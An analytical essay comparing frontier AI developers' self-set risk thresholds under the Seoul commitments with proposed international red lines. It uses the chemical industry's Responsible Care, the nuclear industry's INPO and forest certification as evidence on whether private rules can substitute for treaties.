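# Industry self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and forestry as evidence on whether AI companies' risk thresholds can replace international red lines

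## Developer thresholds, red lines and three older private regimes

In industry self-regulation, firms write rules for their own conduct and check that members follow them. A private regime like this may operate alongside government rules or where there are none. Nuclear utilities in the United States built one after 1979, chemical manufacturers after 1984, and environmental groups and timber buyers together after 1992. Each was a response to an accident or a failed negotiation and has run for more than thirty years, long enough to leave evidence of what it achieved.

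Many of the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish limits on how much danger they will accept from their own models. A campaign backed by former heads of state, Nobel laureates and some of those companies' staff has pressed governments for a treaty of outright prohibitions, known as red lines, but governments have not concluded one. Other industries have also written their own rules where people wanted governments to write them, and their history is partial evidence on whether the companies' limits could replace such a treaty.

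### What developers promised at Seoul

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Many of these developers have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition sets a threshold that rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2024 would fall well short today, and a newcomer who trained its equal now would have no obligations under the commitments, however dangerous the model's abilities remained.

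Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The number later rose to 20.

Each signatory agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". An intolerable-risk threshold is a level of risk or capability that a developer says it will not pass without adequate safeguards. The developer may define it by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by the safeguards in place and the setting in which people will use the model. The developer must explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

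Suppose a developer decides that a model able to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon would pose an intolerable risk. It tests its models for that ability before release and, where appropriate, during training. If a model comes close, the developer adds safeguards, such as changing how the model responds to certain requests or tightening security around its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. The developer then judges how much risk remains and continues if it is below the threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the signatories have promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

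That last promise is stronger than most industry codes contain. But the developer decides where the threshold lies, whether a model has reached it, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders have a say only "as appropriate". The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' documents, found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them.

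Under the Seoul commitments, company thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which the developer's home government is a party. The commitments therefore leave room for rules between states that take precedence over the thresholds.

### Red lines and the call for a treaty

Here, a red line is an AI behaviour or use that states would agree to prohibit outright. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes prohibitions on uses from prohibitions on behaviours. A prohibition on uses limits what people may do with AI. For example, a police force may not use it for mass surveillance of a whole population, even if the system is capable of it. A prohibition on behaviours limits how the system itself may act, so developers must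 design it to comply. For example, a developer would have to show before release that its system will refuse to help build a biological weapon, whatever the user tries.

A red line and a developer's threshold can treat the same hazard differently. One of the sample red lines on the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI system capable of replicating itself without explicit human authorisation. Under a developer's threshold, the same capability would trigger a review, and the developer could continue once it judged its safeguards adequate.

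The sample red lines also contain conditions, so their contrast with company thresholds is less sharp than the word "prohibition" suggests. Weapons that kill "without meaningful human control" would be illegal, but weapons under such control would not. Some company rules also come close to a ban. OpenAI has written that it will halt development of any model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. The campaign counts such rules as emerging red lines. The two instruments differ mainly in who decides whether a system satisfies the condition and what happens if it does not. Under the kind of treaty the campaign wants, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance. Under a threshold,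 the developer decides and is held to its own published policy.

Thresholds also do not cover most prohibitions on uses, since these bind governments and customers more than developers. A developer can still limit uses by contract. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Anthropic held to two such limits in early 2026, when it refused to let the US Department of War use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons under a $200 million contract. Those limits bound one customer of one company and gave no other supplier a reason to refuse the same work.

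The Global Call began on 22 September 2025, during the annual session of the UN General Assembly. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run it. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement mechanisms, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the total later passed 300. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The organisers left the choice of particular prohibitions to scientists and diplomats. Their proposed milestone for the end of 2026 was either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement by willing states that opened talks on a binding treaty. They did not expect a finished treaty by then.

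No treaty on red lines had followed by early December 2026. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, before the call, binds the states that join it. It sets general duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not list capabilities that nobody may build. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a red line in substance, but it is not set out in a treaty.

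Governments now discuss AI often but have agreed on little. In the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It also describes coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, and UN processes that are still young. In November, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons produced only a softened agreement to continue for two more years, the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The next day a UN committee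 approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). States this divided over where to hold the discussion are unlikely to agree soon on a binding list of prohibitions.

### How thresholds came to stand in for an agreement

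Governments first presented company thresholds and state thresholds as two halves of one plan. At the close of the Seoul summit, 27 states and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would decide together where risks become severe. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, but that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. Many companies did publish their own thresholds, so their half of the plan went ahead without the states' half, although nobody had yet argued that it should.

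The nearest thing to such an argument came from Washington in September 2026. On 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a UN Security Council meeting on the risks of frontier AI that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Six days later, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies' commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, though the administration was considering whether to give them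 legal force.

None of these statements is an explicit claim that company thresholds make red lines unnecessary. Kratsios did not say so in the remarks that reporters quoted, and "police yourselves" is a journalist's summary of an accord about controls and audits. Still, a government that rejects international rules and accepts the companies' own controls in the same week has in effect adopted that position. The explicit version, the substitution argument, is that AI thresholds can take the place of red lines because earlier private regimes took the place of state rules. The more cautious stopgap argument is only that thresholds are worth accepting until states agree on red lines.

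At the same Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies have both written thresholds, asked states to set safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took them to be saying that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world". Their appeal should be discounted somewhat, because a common rule would also bind their competitors and a company risks little by asking for a treaty that its own government has just refused. Even so, supporters of the substitution argument cannot cite the people who wrote the thresholds as authorities for it, and have to rely on the record of other industries.

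Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary safety initiatives can serve an important function for AI. They made five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators, so their proposal includes a public authority.

A comparison between AI and an older technology can be useful even if the two are not closely alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear precedents to AI, makes this point in reply to the common objection that AI differs too much from older technologies. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But while a warning from history can tolerate large differences between the cases, the argument that companies' thresholds can replace international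 red lines cannot. The success of self-regulation for reactors is evidence that it will work for AI only if the two cases match in whatever made it work.

### The three older regimes

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme. On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people nearby. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association launched Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. National trade associations write the rules, which cover areas including process safety, emergency planning and waste. In the early American version,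 each firm assessed its own compliance and reported the result to the association. Outside auditors began checking compliance in the 2000s.

After a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partially melted down on 28 March 1979, the presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The American utilities with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO writes the performance criteria, drawing on the utilities' experience. About every two years, its staff and engineers on loan from other utilities visit each plant and grade it. The grades go to the utility's management and are not public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, also inspects plants and can order them to shut down.

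Of these regimes, forest certification has origins most like those of the AI thresholds, because it began after governments failed to agree on a treaty. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments could not agree on a binding forest convention and adopted only a non-binding statement of principles. In 1993 environmental groups, timber traders and representatives of indigenous peoples founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which lets producers label wood from forests that meet its standards. Its members now vote on those standards in environmental, social and economic chambers, which have equal weight. Certification companies accredited by the FSC check whether forests meet the standards. This is called third-party certification because the auditor is neither the forest owner nor the owner's trade association, although the owner chooses and pays the auditor.

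## What it means for private rules to replace state rules

Responsible Care, INPO and the FSC all operate in countries that also have laws on pollution, reactor safety or forestry. Claiming that one of them replaced state rules therefore requires a definition of replacement strict enough that a regime could fail to meet it. A hypothetical paint plant helps compare possible definitions. The plant once released 30 kilograms of solvent into a river every day. A law now limits it to 10 kilograms a day, its trade association's code sets a limit of 4, and the plant releases 4.

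A private rule *replaces* a state rule when it achieves what an absent or withdrawn state rule would have achieved, with no public authority behind it. The paint plant would be an example if its country had no law on solvent and no prospect of one, and the code alone held the plant to 4 kilograms. A private rule *supplements* a state rule when it adds to one that stays in force. On the simplest reading, the plant's code supplements the law, since the law accounts for the fall from 30 to 10 kilograms and the code for the fall from 10 to 4.

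A private rule *pre-empts* a state rule when it makes the state less likely to adopt one on the same matter. The code would have pre-empted a state rule if legislators had drafted a 2-kilogram limit and then shelved it because the code seemed good enough. A state *delegates* when it relies on a private body's work to meet a public requirement but keeps the power to take the task back. The environment ministry would be delegating if it accepted the association's audit as proof that the plant was within the legal limit.

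Replacement and pre-emption both leave a private rule where a state rule might have been, but replacement depends on what factories do, while pre-emption depends on what legislators do. A code pre-empts a law without replacing it if the bill dies and the plant then gradually returns to 30 kilograms, leaving the river unprotected. A code can also replace a law without pre-empting one, if no legislature would have acted anyway.

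The difference between a supplement and delegation would show if the trade association closed. A ministry that had merely welcomed the code would carry on as before, but one that had relied on the audits would have to send its own inspectors, and it might not have any. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, points out that governments with weak regulatory capacity cannot resume the tasks they hand over when the private body fails, because they handed them over for lack of that capacity. Such a government has only a formal power to take the task back, so its position is close to replacement.

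Researchers on forest certification use similar words with different meanings. *Seeing the trees for the forest* (Depoorter and Marx, 2022) reports a typology by Lambin and colleagues that sorts the relations between public and private rules into complementary, substitutive and antagonistic. In a substitutive relation, a government absorbs private rules into its own law, which is almost the reverse of private rules replacing state rules. Complementary relations cover private rules that reinforce public ones and private rules that fill gaps in public policy, so the category includes both supplements and possible replacements. In an antagonistic relation, the two sets of rules prescribe conflicting practices.

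Depoorter and Marx also give real examples of delegation. Two laws against illegal timber, the European Union's Timber Regulation of 2010 and a South Korean law of 2017, accepted certificates such as the FSC's as credible evidence that an importer had met legal requirements. In 2018 Gabon made every forestry concession permit conditional on FSC certification by 2022. In these cases private auditors check compliance, but governments control access to the market or the forest.

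### Three tasks and two thought experiments

Regulation involves three tasks: writing the rule, checking whether firms comply, and punishing those that do not. A private regime can do one of these without the state and depend on the state for another. Grabs, Auld and Cashore's *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* defines private regulation by its rules, its monitoring and enforcement, and the preferential treatment that compliant firms receive, such as a better reputation or access to a market. The definition includes rewards partly because private bodies have few ways to punish. A paint industry association, for example, could expel a plant but could not close it. In the nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can grade reactors but cannot shut them down.

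Other scholars have also found that a single label for a whole regime hides too much. Renckens (2020), in *Disaggregating public‐private governance interactions*, distinguishes four features of a private regime in which a public authority may intervene, and argues that the nature of the interaction becomes clear only at the level of these features. Börzel places regimes on a scale from public regulation without private involvement, through delegation and joint regulation, to private self-regulation without public involvement, and observes that this last type is rare even as a concept. A scheme that looks private may also have involved officials from the beginning. Schulz (2013), in *New Governance and Industry Culture*, found that the first American forest certification, the American Tree Farm System of the 1940s, began as a partnership in which state employees and industry enforced standards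 together.

To judge whether a private rule replaces a state rule, we have to consider how firms would behave under the private rule alone and how they would behave under the state rule alone.

Removing the state rule has to mean more than repealing it. If parliament repealed the solvent limit but could restore it next year, the plant's owner might stay at 4 kilograms to give parliament no reason to. State backing is the credible prospect that a public authority will inspect, punish or legislate if the private regime fails, and the experiment has to take that prospect away too. The paint plant might respond in four ways:

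| Without the state rule or any prospect of one | Without the code, law still in force | What explains the 4 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 | Rises to 10 | The code, which could replace the law |
| Returns to 30 | Rises to 10 | The code with the state behind it, which is a supplement |
| Returns to 30 | Stays at 4 | The state, perhaps because the owner expects a stricter limit; the code adds nothing |
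| Stays at 4 | Stays at 4 | Unclear until both rules go at once |

In the last row, either rule may be enough on its own, or neither may matter because the plant can resell the solvent it recovers. Only removing both rules would show which explanation is right. If the plant then returned to 30 kilograms, the code would be a true substitute for the law.

The same experiments can test whether a private body has replaced the state in a single task. Suppose the ministry dismissed its inspectors and the plant stayed at 4 kilograms because the association's auditor would report a breach to the public prosecutor. The auditor would have replaced the inspectors, but the regime would still depend on the state to punish breaches.

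Nobody can run these experiments on a real industry, so researchers look for close approximations, such as a country that never had the law or a year when the threat of legislation faded. Comparing firms that joined a scheme with firms that did not is the easiest method, but also the most prone to error, because firms that join may already differ from those that stay out. This bias is known as self-selection. If the paint plant installed its solvent recovery unit the year before it signed the code, researchers comparing it with non-members would credit the code with a reduction that had already happened.

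### The premises of the substitution argument

The substitution argument moves from a claim about older industries to a claim about AI, and it needs four premises:

- Effect: the private rules changed what firms did.
- Independence: they would have changed it without state backing.
- Coverage: they reached the firms that mattered, meaning those that created most of the risk.
- Likeness: AI thresholds share the features that produced the result.

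Removing the private rule tests whether it has an effect, and removing the state rule along with its backing tests whether the private rule works independently. Neither experiment on one plant can test whether the private rule covers enough plants, because a plant that has never signed the code may be a mile upstream. How much coverage is enough depends on the hazard. Solvent pollution adds up across sources, so a code that reaches the sources of three quarters of the solvent can do about three quarters of the possible good. If one release from one site could poison the whole river for a generation, a code that reached all the sites but one might do little good. Some proposed red lines for AI, such as the one on help with biological weapons, concern hazards of this second kind.

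The argument does not require all three older regimes to have succeeded. One would be enough if it met the conditions of effect, independence and coverage together and if AI thresholds resembled it. Showing effect for reactors and independence for forests would not be enough, because no single regime would then have met all three conditions. The argument also depends on all four of its premises. If each has an 80 per cent probability given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of all four is only about 41 per cent. If a premise failed, AI thresholds might still work, but the older industries would not be the reason to expect it.

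The historical record provides evidence on effect, coverage and independence. Economists and political scientists have also explained why independence might fail and when it might hold.

### Free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard

A profit-seeking firm needs a reason to do more than the law requires. Lenox (2003), in the working paper *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, doubts that altruism can be that reason for long, because shareholders will remove altruistic managers or cheaper rivals will undersell their firms. A more plausible reason is outside pressure, such as the threat of a law, a boycott, a lawsuit or a protest that holds up a permit. Outsiders usually cannot tell clean firms from dirty ones, so they blame the whole industry for its worst member. The industry's reputation then becomes a collective good, from which every firm benefits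 whether or not it contributes. If outsiders could tell the firms apart, each firm would have its own reason to clean up and would not need an association.

The result is free riding. Suppose there are ten paint plants on the river, and following the code costs each one $3 million a year. Each plant that complies improves the industry's reputation enough to bring $1 million a year to each of the ten. If all comply, each gains $10 million, spends $3 million and ends up $7 million ahead. But a plant that quits saves $3 million and loses only the $1 million that its own compliance brought it, so it is $2 million better off whatever the others do. Every owner has the same incentive to quit, so the code collapses, although all ten would have preferred it to survive.

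Now suppose the legislature announces that it will pass a law costing each plant $5 million unless at least six plants comply. When exactly six comply, none of them gains by leaving, because a plant that left would save $2 million but incur the law's $5 million cost. The other four continue to free-ride. Lenox cites a similar model by Segerson and Dawson, in which firms take part so long as membership costs them less than the scheme's failure would. The model explains how private regimes can last with partial membership. It also implies that their stability depends on a threat from outside the association, though not necessarily from the state. A boycott that cost each plant $5 million would have the same effect, if customers could sustain one.

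Two more problems, adverse selection and moral hazard, arise when membership itself has value. A firm that has signed a recognised code can cite its signature in court as evidence of due care, and customers may take the signature as a sign of quality. If nobody screens applicants, these benefits attract firms with poor records that need the protection, which is adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after firms join. Members already have the protection, so they have less reason to spend money on safety, and as they cut back, the standard of common practice against which a court might judge them also falls.

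Lenox recommends that associations address both problems by checking their members and expelling those that fail. Lenox and a colleague compared four trade association programmes covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. They found that at least one programme tended to attract firms that polluted more, and another tended to attract cleaner firms. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. Four programmes are too few to show that expulsion was the reason, and Lenox presents this explanation as speculation. Expulsion also cannot affect free riders, because they never joined.

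Some private regimes have punished offenders with little help from a state. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys from the traps of neighbours who overfished, and eleventh-century Maghribi traders in the Mediterranean who ostracised anyone who broke their commercial code. These are the best examples of independence from the state, but a modern trade association cannot legally copy them. Civil law forbids it to destroy a rival's property, and antitrust law forbids it to organise a boycott or raise a competitor's costs. A firm that dislikes a penalty can also resign from the association. Modern states have taken away many of the tools that made older private regimes self-sufficient, so a regime operating under their law may need more state support than the lobstermen did.

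Better information could remove much of the collective problem by letting outsiders punish individual firms. Lenox's example is the Toxic Release Inventory, the Environmental Protection Agency's database of emissions from American factories. Customers and campaigners who use it to put pressure on a polluter are therefore relying on a public authority for the checking.

### The shadow of hierarchy

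Political scientists say that private parties negotiate in the "shadow of hierarchy" when a government could step in and impose a decision over their objections. The state can then influence private agreements that it does not impose. Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, applied the idea to industrial self-regulation in Europe, in technically complex fields where politicians increasingly rely on private actors.

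Börzel gives three reasons why the shadow matters. The threat of an imposed rule leads firms to accept a voluntary one closer to the public interest. It also discourages them from breaking their word later, which matters because business associations seldom have strong enough sanctions of their own. And a government that can overrule an agreement can also review it. But as the government grows stronger, firms have more reason to co-operate while the government has less reason to share its authority with them. Börzel therefore expects private governance to work best under a government of medium strength, and finds a paradox under the weakest governments, where private rules are most needed but least likely to be effective.

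No government stands above states to enforce either a treaty on red lines or the company rules proposed in its place. A treaty would, however, oblige each state to use its own regulators and courts against firms on its territory. If the theory is right that self-regulation depends on the threat of state regulation, that threat must come from an AI developer's home state, and it is very weak if that state has promised not to regulate.

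Whether private rules work also depends on the kind of problem. Grabs and colleagues report that game theorists expect them to do well on coordination problems, where every firm gains by following the same rule as the others. A common thread size for paint tins needs no inspectors, because a maker that ignores it cannot sell lids. In a cooperation problem, a firm that complies gives up something that a rival can keep by cheating, so shirking is likely. The many technical standards that industries have set for themselves are therefore weak evidence that they can regulate safety without the state. A developer that holds back a dangerous but profitable model faces a cooperation problem with any competitor willing to release one. On this account too, the state remains in the background, and Grabs and colleagues borrow another scholar's phrase for it, the "gorilla in the closet".

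Intermodal transport, the movement of freight by a combination of road, rail and water, is an awkward case for the theory. Meyer studied the industry's attempt to regulate itself under a threat of legislation from the European Commission. Those involved found the threat very credible, which is the theory's main condition, and the European institutions had comparatively strong control over the private process, but the threat did not have the predicted effect. So a credible threat does not guarantee good private rules. However, the case cannot support the independence premise, which requires that good private rules can arise without a threat, because a threat was present.

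The better case for independence comes from places where the state is weak. Renckens, in *Private Governance and Public Authority*, describes a view in which private governance thrives especially where public rules are missing or ineffective. That shows only that private rules appear in such places. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, go further and argue that governance can work without a strong shadow of hierarchy, because other pressures can do the same job. Börzel describes four:

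- The shadow of anarchy. Firms provide a public good themselves because they cannot do business without it and no government will supply it. In South Africa, multinational companies invested heavily in the fight against HIV/AIDS.
- An external shadow of hierarchy. An international organisation, or the government of the country where a multinational has its headquarters, holds the firm to a standard abroad.
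- The shadow of the market. Campaigners and customers threaten a brand.
- The shadow of community. Local people or fellow firms enforce shared norms, as when South African mining companies press one another because one bad firm can lower share prices across the sector.

These pressures are real, but not all of them are independent of the state. The external shadow still comes from a state. Market pressure, as Börzel describes it, often rests on norms that states or international organisations helped to set, and on consumers who live in well-governed countries. The shadows of anarchy and community depend less on the state, but anarchy leads firms to supply only as much of the good as they need. The South African companies' programmes, for example, covered employees and their families, and it took pressure from society to extend them. An AI developer under the same incentive would guard against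 accidents that would ruin it, but would have less reason to guard against harms that fell mostly on other people.

Börzel and Risse's later work moved the debate away from threats. In *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, Börzel (2012) accepted that the shadow of hierarchy may have equivalents but held that statehood contributes more than the threat of regulation. *Governance Under Anarchy* (Börzel and Risse 2021) attributes good governance in areas of weak statehood to fair and transparent institutions, governors whom people accept as legitimate, and trust among citizens. This is the most hopeful version of independence, but it is demanding because an AI developer that sets its own threshold and judges its own compliance would have to earn acceptance from people who had no part in either decision.

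### The stopgap argument

The stopgap argument requires that thresholds do some good while governments negotiate, even if part of that good comes from the expectation that governments will act. It also requires that private rules do not delay public ones. The substitution argument does not need this second premise, because if thresholds could replace red lines, a delay would do little harm. If they are only a partial measure, every extra year of waiting does harm.

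In fact a short delay is tolerable, and simple arithmetic shows how short. Suppose that thresholds cut the yearly risk by a fraction *e*, that red lines would cut it by a larger fraction *r*, and that without thresholds states would reach agreement in *T* years. Thresholds lengthen the wait by *D* years. If the underlying risk is steady, thresholds are worth having when

*e* × *T* > (*r* − *e*) × *D*.

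The left side is the protection thresholds give during the years when there would have been no treaty anyway. The right side is the protection lost during the extra years of delay. If thresholds cut the risk by 20 per cent, red lines would cut it by 80 per cent, and agreement is six years away, thresholds are worth having only if they delay agreement by less than two years. If states would never have agreed, *T* has no limit and thresholds are worth having whatever their weaknesses. If thresholds end negotiations that would otherwise have succeeded, *D* has no limit and thresholds are not worth having. A formal model and some experiments address the size of this delay.

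Firms' reasons for regulating themselves suggest that private rules will often delay state rules. Lenox calls the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure on firms to self-regulate, and notes that the American chemical association gave avoiding costly government intervention as one of its reasons for Responsible Care. A firm with that motive gets what it wants only if the law comes later or not at all, whereas a firm responding to customers or lawsuits has no such stake in delay. The case for thresholds as a stopgap therefore depends partly on which pressure produced them, because the threat of legislation can make a private rule stricter but also give the firms that adopt it a reason to keep legislation from passing.

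Schulz proposes judging such regimes mainly by whether they displace stricter legislation and by how well they include the people affected compared with a democratic process. By the first standard, the paint association's code would fail if it limited the plant to 4 kilograms and prevented a law that would have limited it to 2.

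## Rules without penalties: Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is a good test of the effect premise, that private rules changed what firms did, because many American chemical firms never joined it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in other concentrated industries almost every firm adopts self-regulation at about the same time, leaving no outsiders to compare with the members. American chemical plants have also had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987, which gives researchers data from before the programme began. Researchers have found no reduction in pollution that they can credit to Responsible Care, though it may have prevented some accidents.

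### What members had to do

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's own polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The American association responded with Responsible Care, which King and Lenox describe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the first major statistical study of the programme. Members ratified the programme in October 1989, which made participation compulsory for them. By the late 1990s the association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output.

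Each member accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 management practices and covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship, which means looking after a product once it has left the factory.

These practices were standards for inputs, meaning the procedures a firm ran and the specialists it employed, and they set no level of pollution or safety for it to reach. The pollution prevention code required a firm to keep reducing its wastes and releases, but the firm decided how and by how much. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices, by phasing out a solvent or by redesigning a production process. The paint plant in the earlier example could have met this code while releasing 30 kilograms of solvent a day.

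Every year each member assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), reports that at first there was no deadline, and that only a consultant hired by the association to add up the results knew how any one firm was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began to pass the names of lagging firms to one of its committees, which urged those firms to do more. From 1998 each firm had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their compliance and send them the ranking.

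The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any firm that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled no firms by the time of King and Lenox's study. One board member described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to Nash, some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. Antitrust law limits such penalties, but the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, still ended three memberships in 1995 and later nine more when firms refused outside checks of their compliance with its own code. The manufacturers' lack of penalties was therefore at least partly a choice, which is understandable because their association depends on members' fees.

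From the mid-1990s a member company could ask for a review by managers from other chemical companies and a few outsiders, including someone from the local community. The reviewers confirmed, for example, that the company had a written plan for transport accidents, but they did not judge whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

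Responsible Care members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about them. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, after peer reviews had begun, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

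In June 2002 the association approved a much stricter system. It launched third-party certification in 2004 and made it compulsory from 2005. Every member had to obtain a certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Outside auditors checked whether a firm had the required management practices, but the firm still set its own targets.

### Why members and outsiders are hard to compare

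Because of self-selection, a simple comparison of members with outsiders can make a useful programme look harmful. Suppose that without any programme, plants with old equipment would cut their emissions by 2 per cent a year and plants with newer equipment by 6 per cent. The owners of the old plants expect lawsuits, so they join, and the programme helps them double their yearly cut to 4 per cent. A researcher who compares members with outsiders will see cuts of 4 and 6 per cent, and may wrongly conclude that the programme slowed its members down.

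The error can also be in the opposite direction, as it would be for the paint plant that installed its recovery unit before signing the code.

One remedy is matching, which compares each member with outsiders that are similar in size, branch of the industry and other characteristics. It works only if the researcher has recorded every difference that matters. Another remedy, fixed effects, compares each plant with itself before and after it joined, which removes any difference between plants that stays constant over time. It requires enough plants that joined or left during the study.

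A third remedy is to use what economists call an instrument, something that pushed a firm into the programme but could not have affected the plant under study in any other way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical, which has plants in several states. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Changes at plants like that one are better evidence of what the programme does. However, the method depends on the instrument being valid, which no statistical test can prove.

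### No sign of lower emissions

King and Lenox used the federal Toxic Release Inventory to follow 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care members owned about a third of the facilities. Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the size of accidental spill that requires an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

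Large plants and certain branches of the industry release more than others even when managers run them well. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally release, separately for each branch and year:

*predicted emissions* = *a* + *b* × *size* + *c* × *size*²

Size is the number of employees, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the values that best fit the facilities in that branch and year. A facility that released more than the formula predicted was dirtier than its peers.

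Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. Membership was also more common among larger firms, firms that specialised in chemicals and firms whose names business students recognised when King and Lenox surveyed them. The higher membership among dirty firms fits adverse selection, but many of these firms may simply have stayed in a trade association that had added a new condition. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the programme after 1990, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that firms that had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed were much more likely to be in the programme later.

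In King and Lenox's simpler statistical model, Responsible Care members cleaned up more slowly, relative to their peers, than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or facility with itself over time, but that was a weak test because only the few that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 could contribute to it. They were cautious about saying that the programme had done harm and more confident that it had not sped up its members' progress.

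Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. An association could truthfully have advertised large reductions by its members, but non-members were also making large reductions. After 1990 non-members' reductions sped up, while members' continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the firms that had not joined. Non-members may also have been responding to new chemical safety laws, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

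Members may also have appeared to pollute more in 1990 because they reported their releases more carefully. If so, they had less pollution to cut than the figures suggested, and the difference in reporting would partly explain their apparently slower progress.

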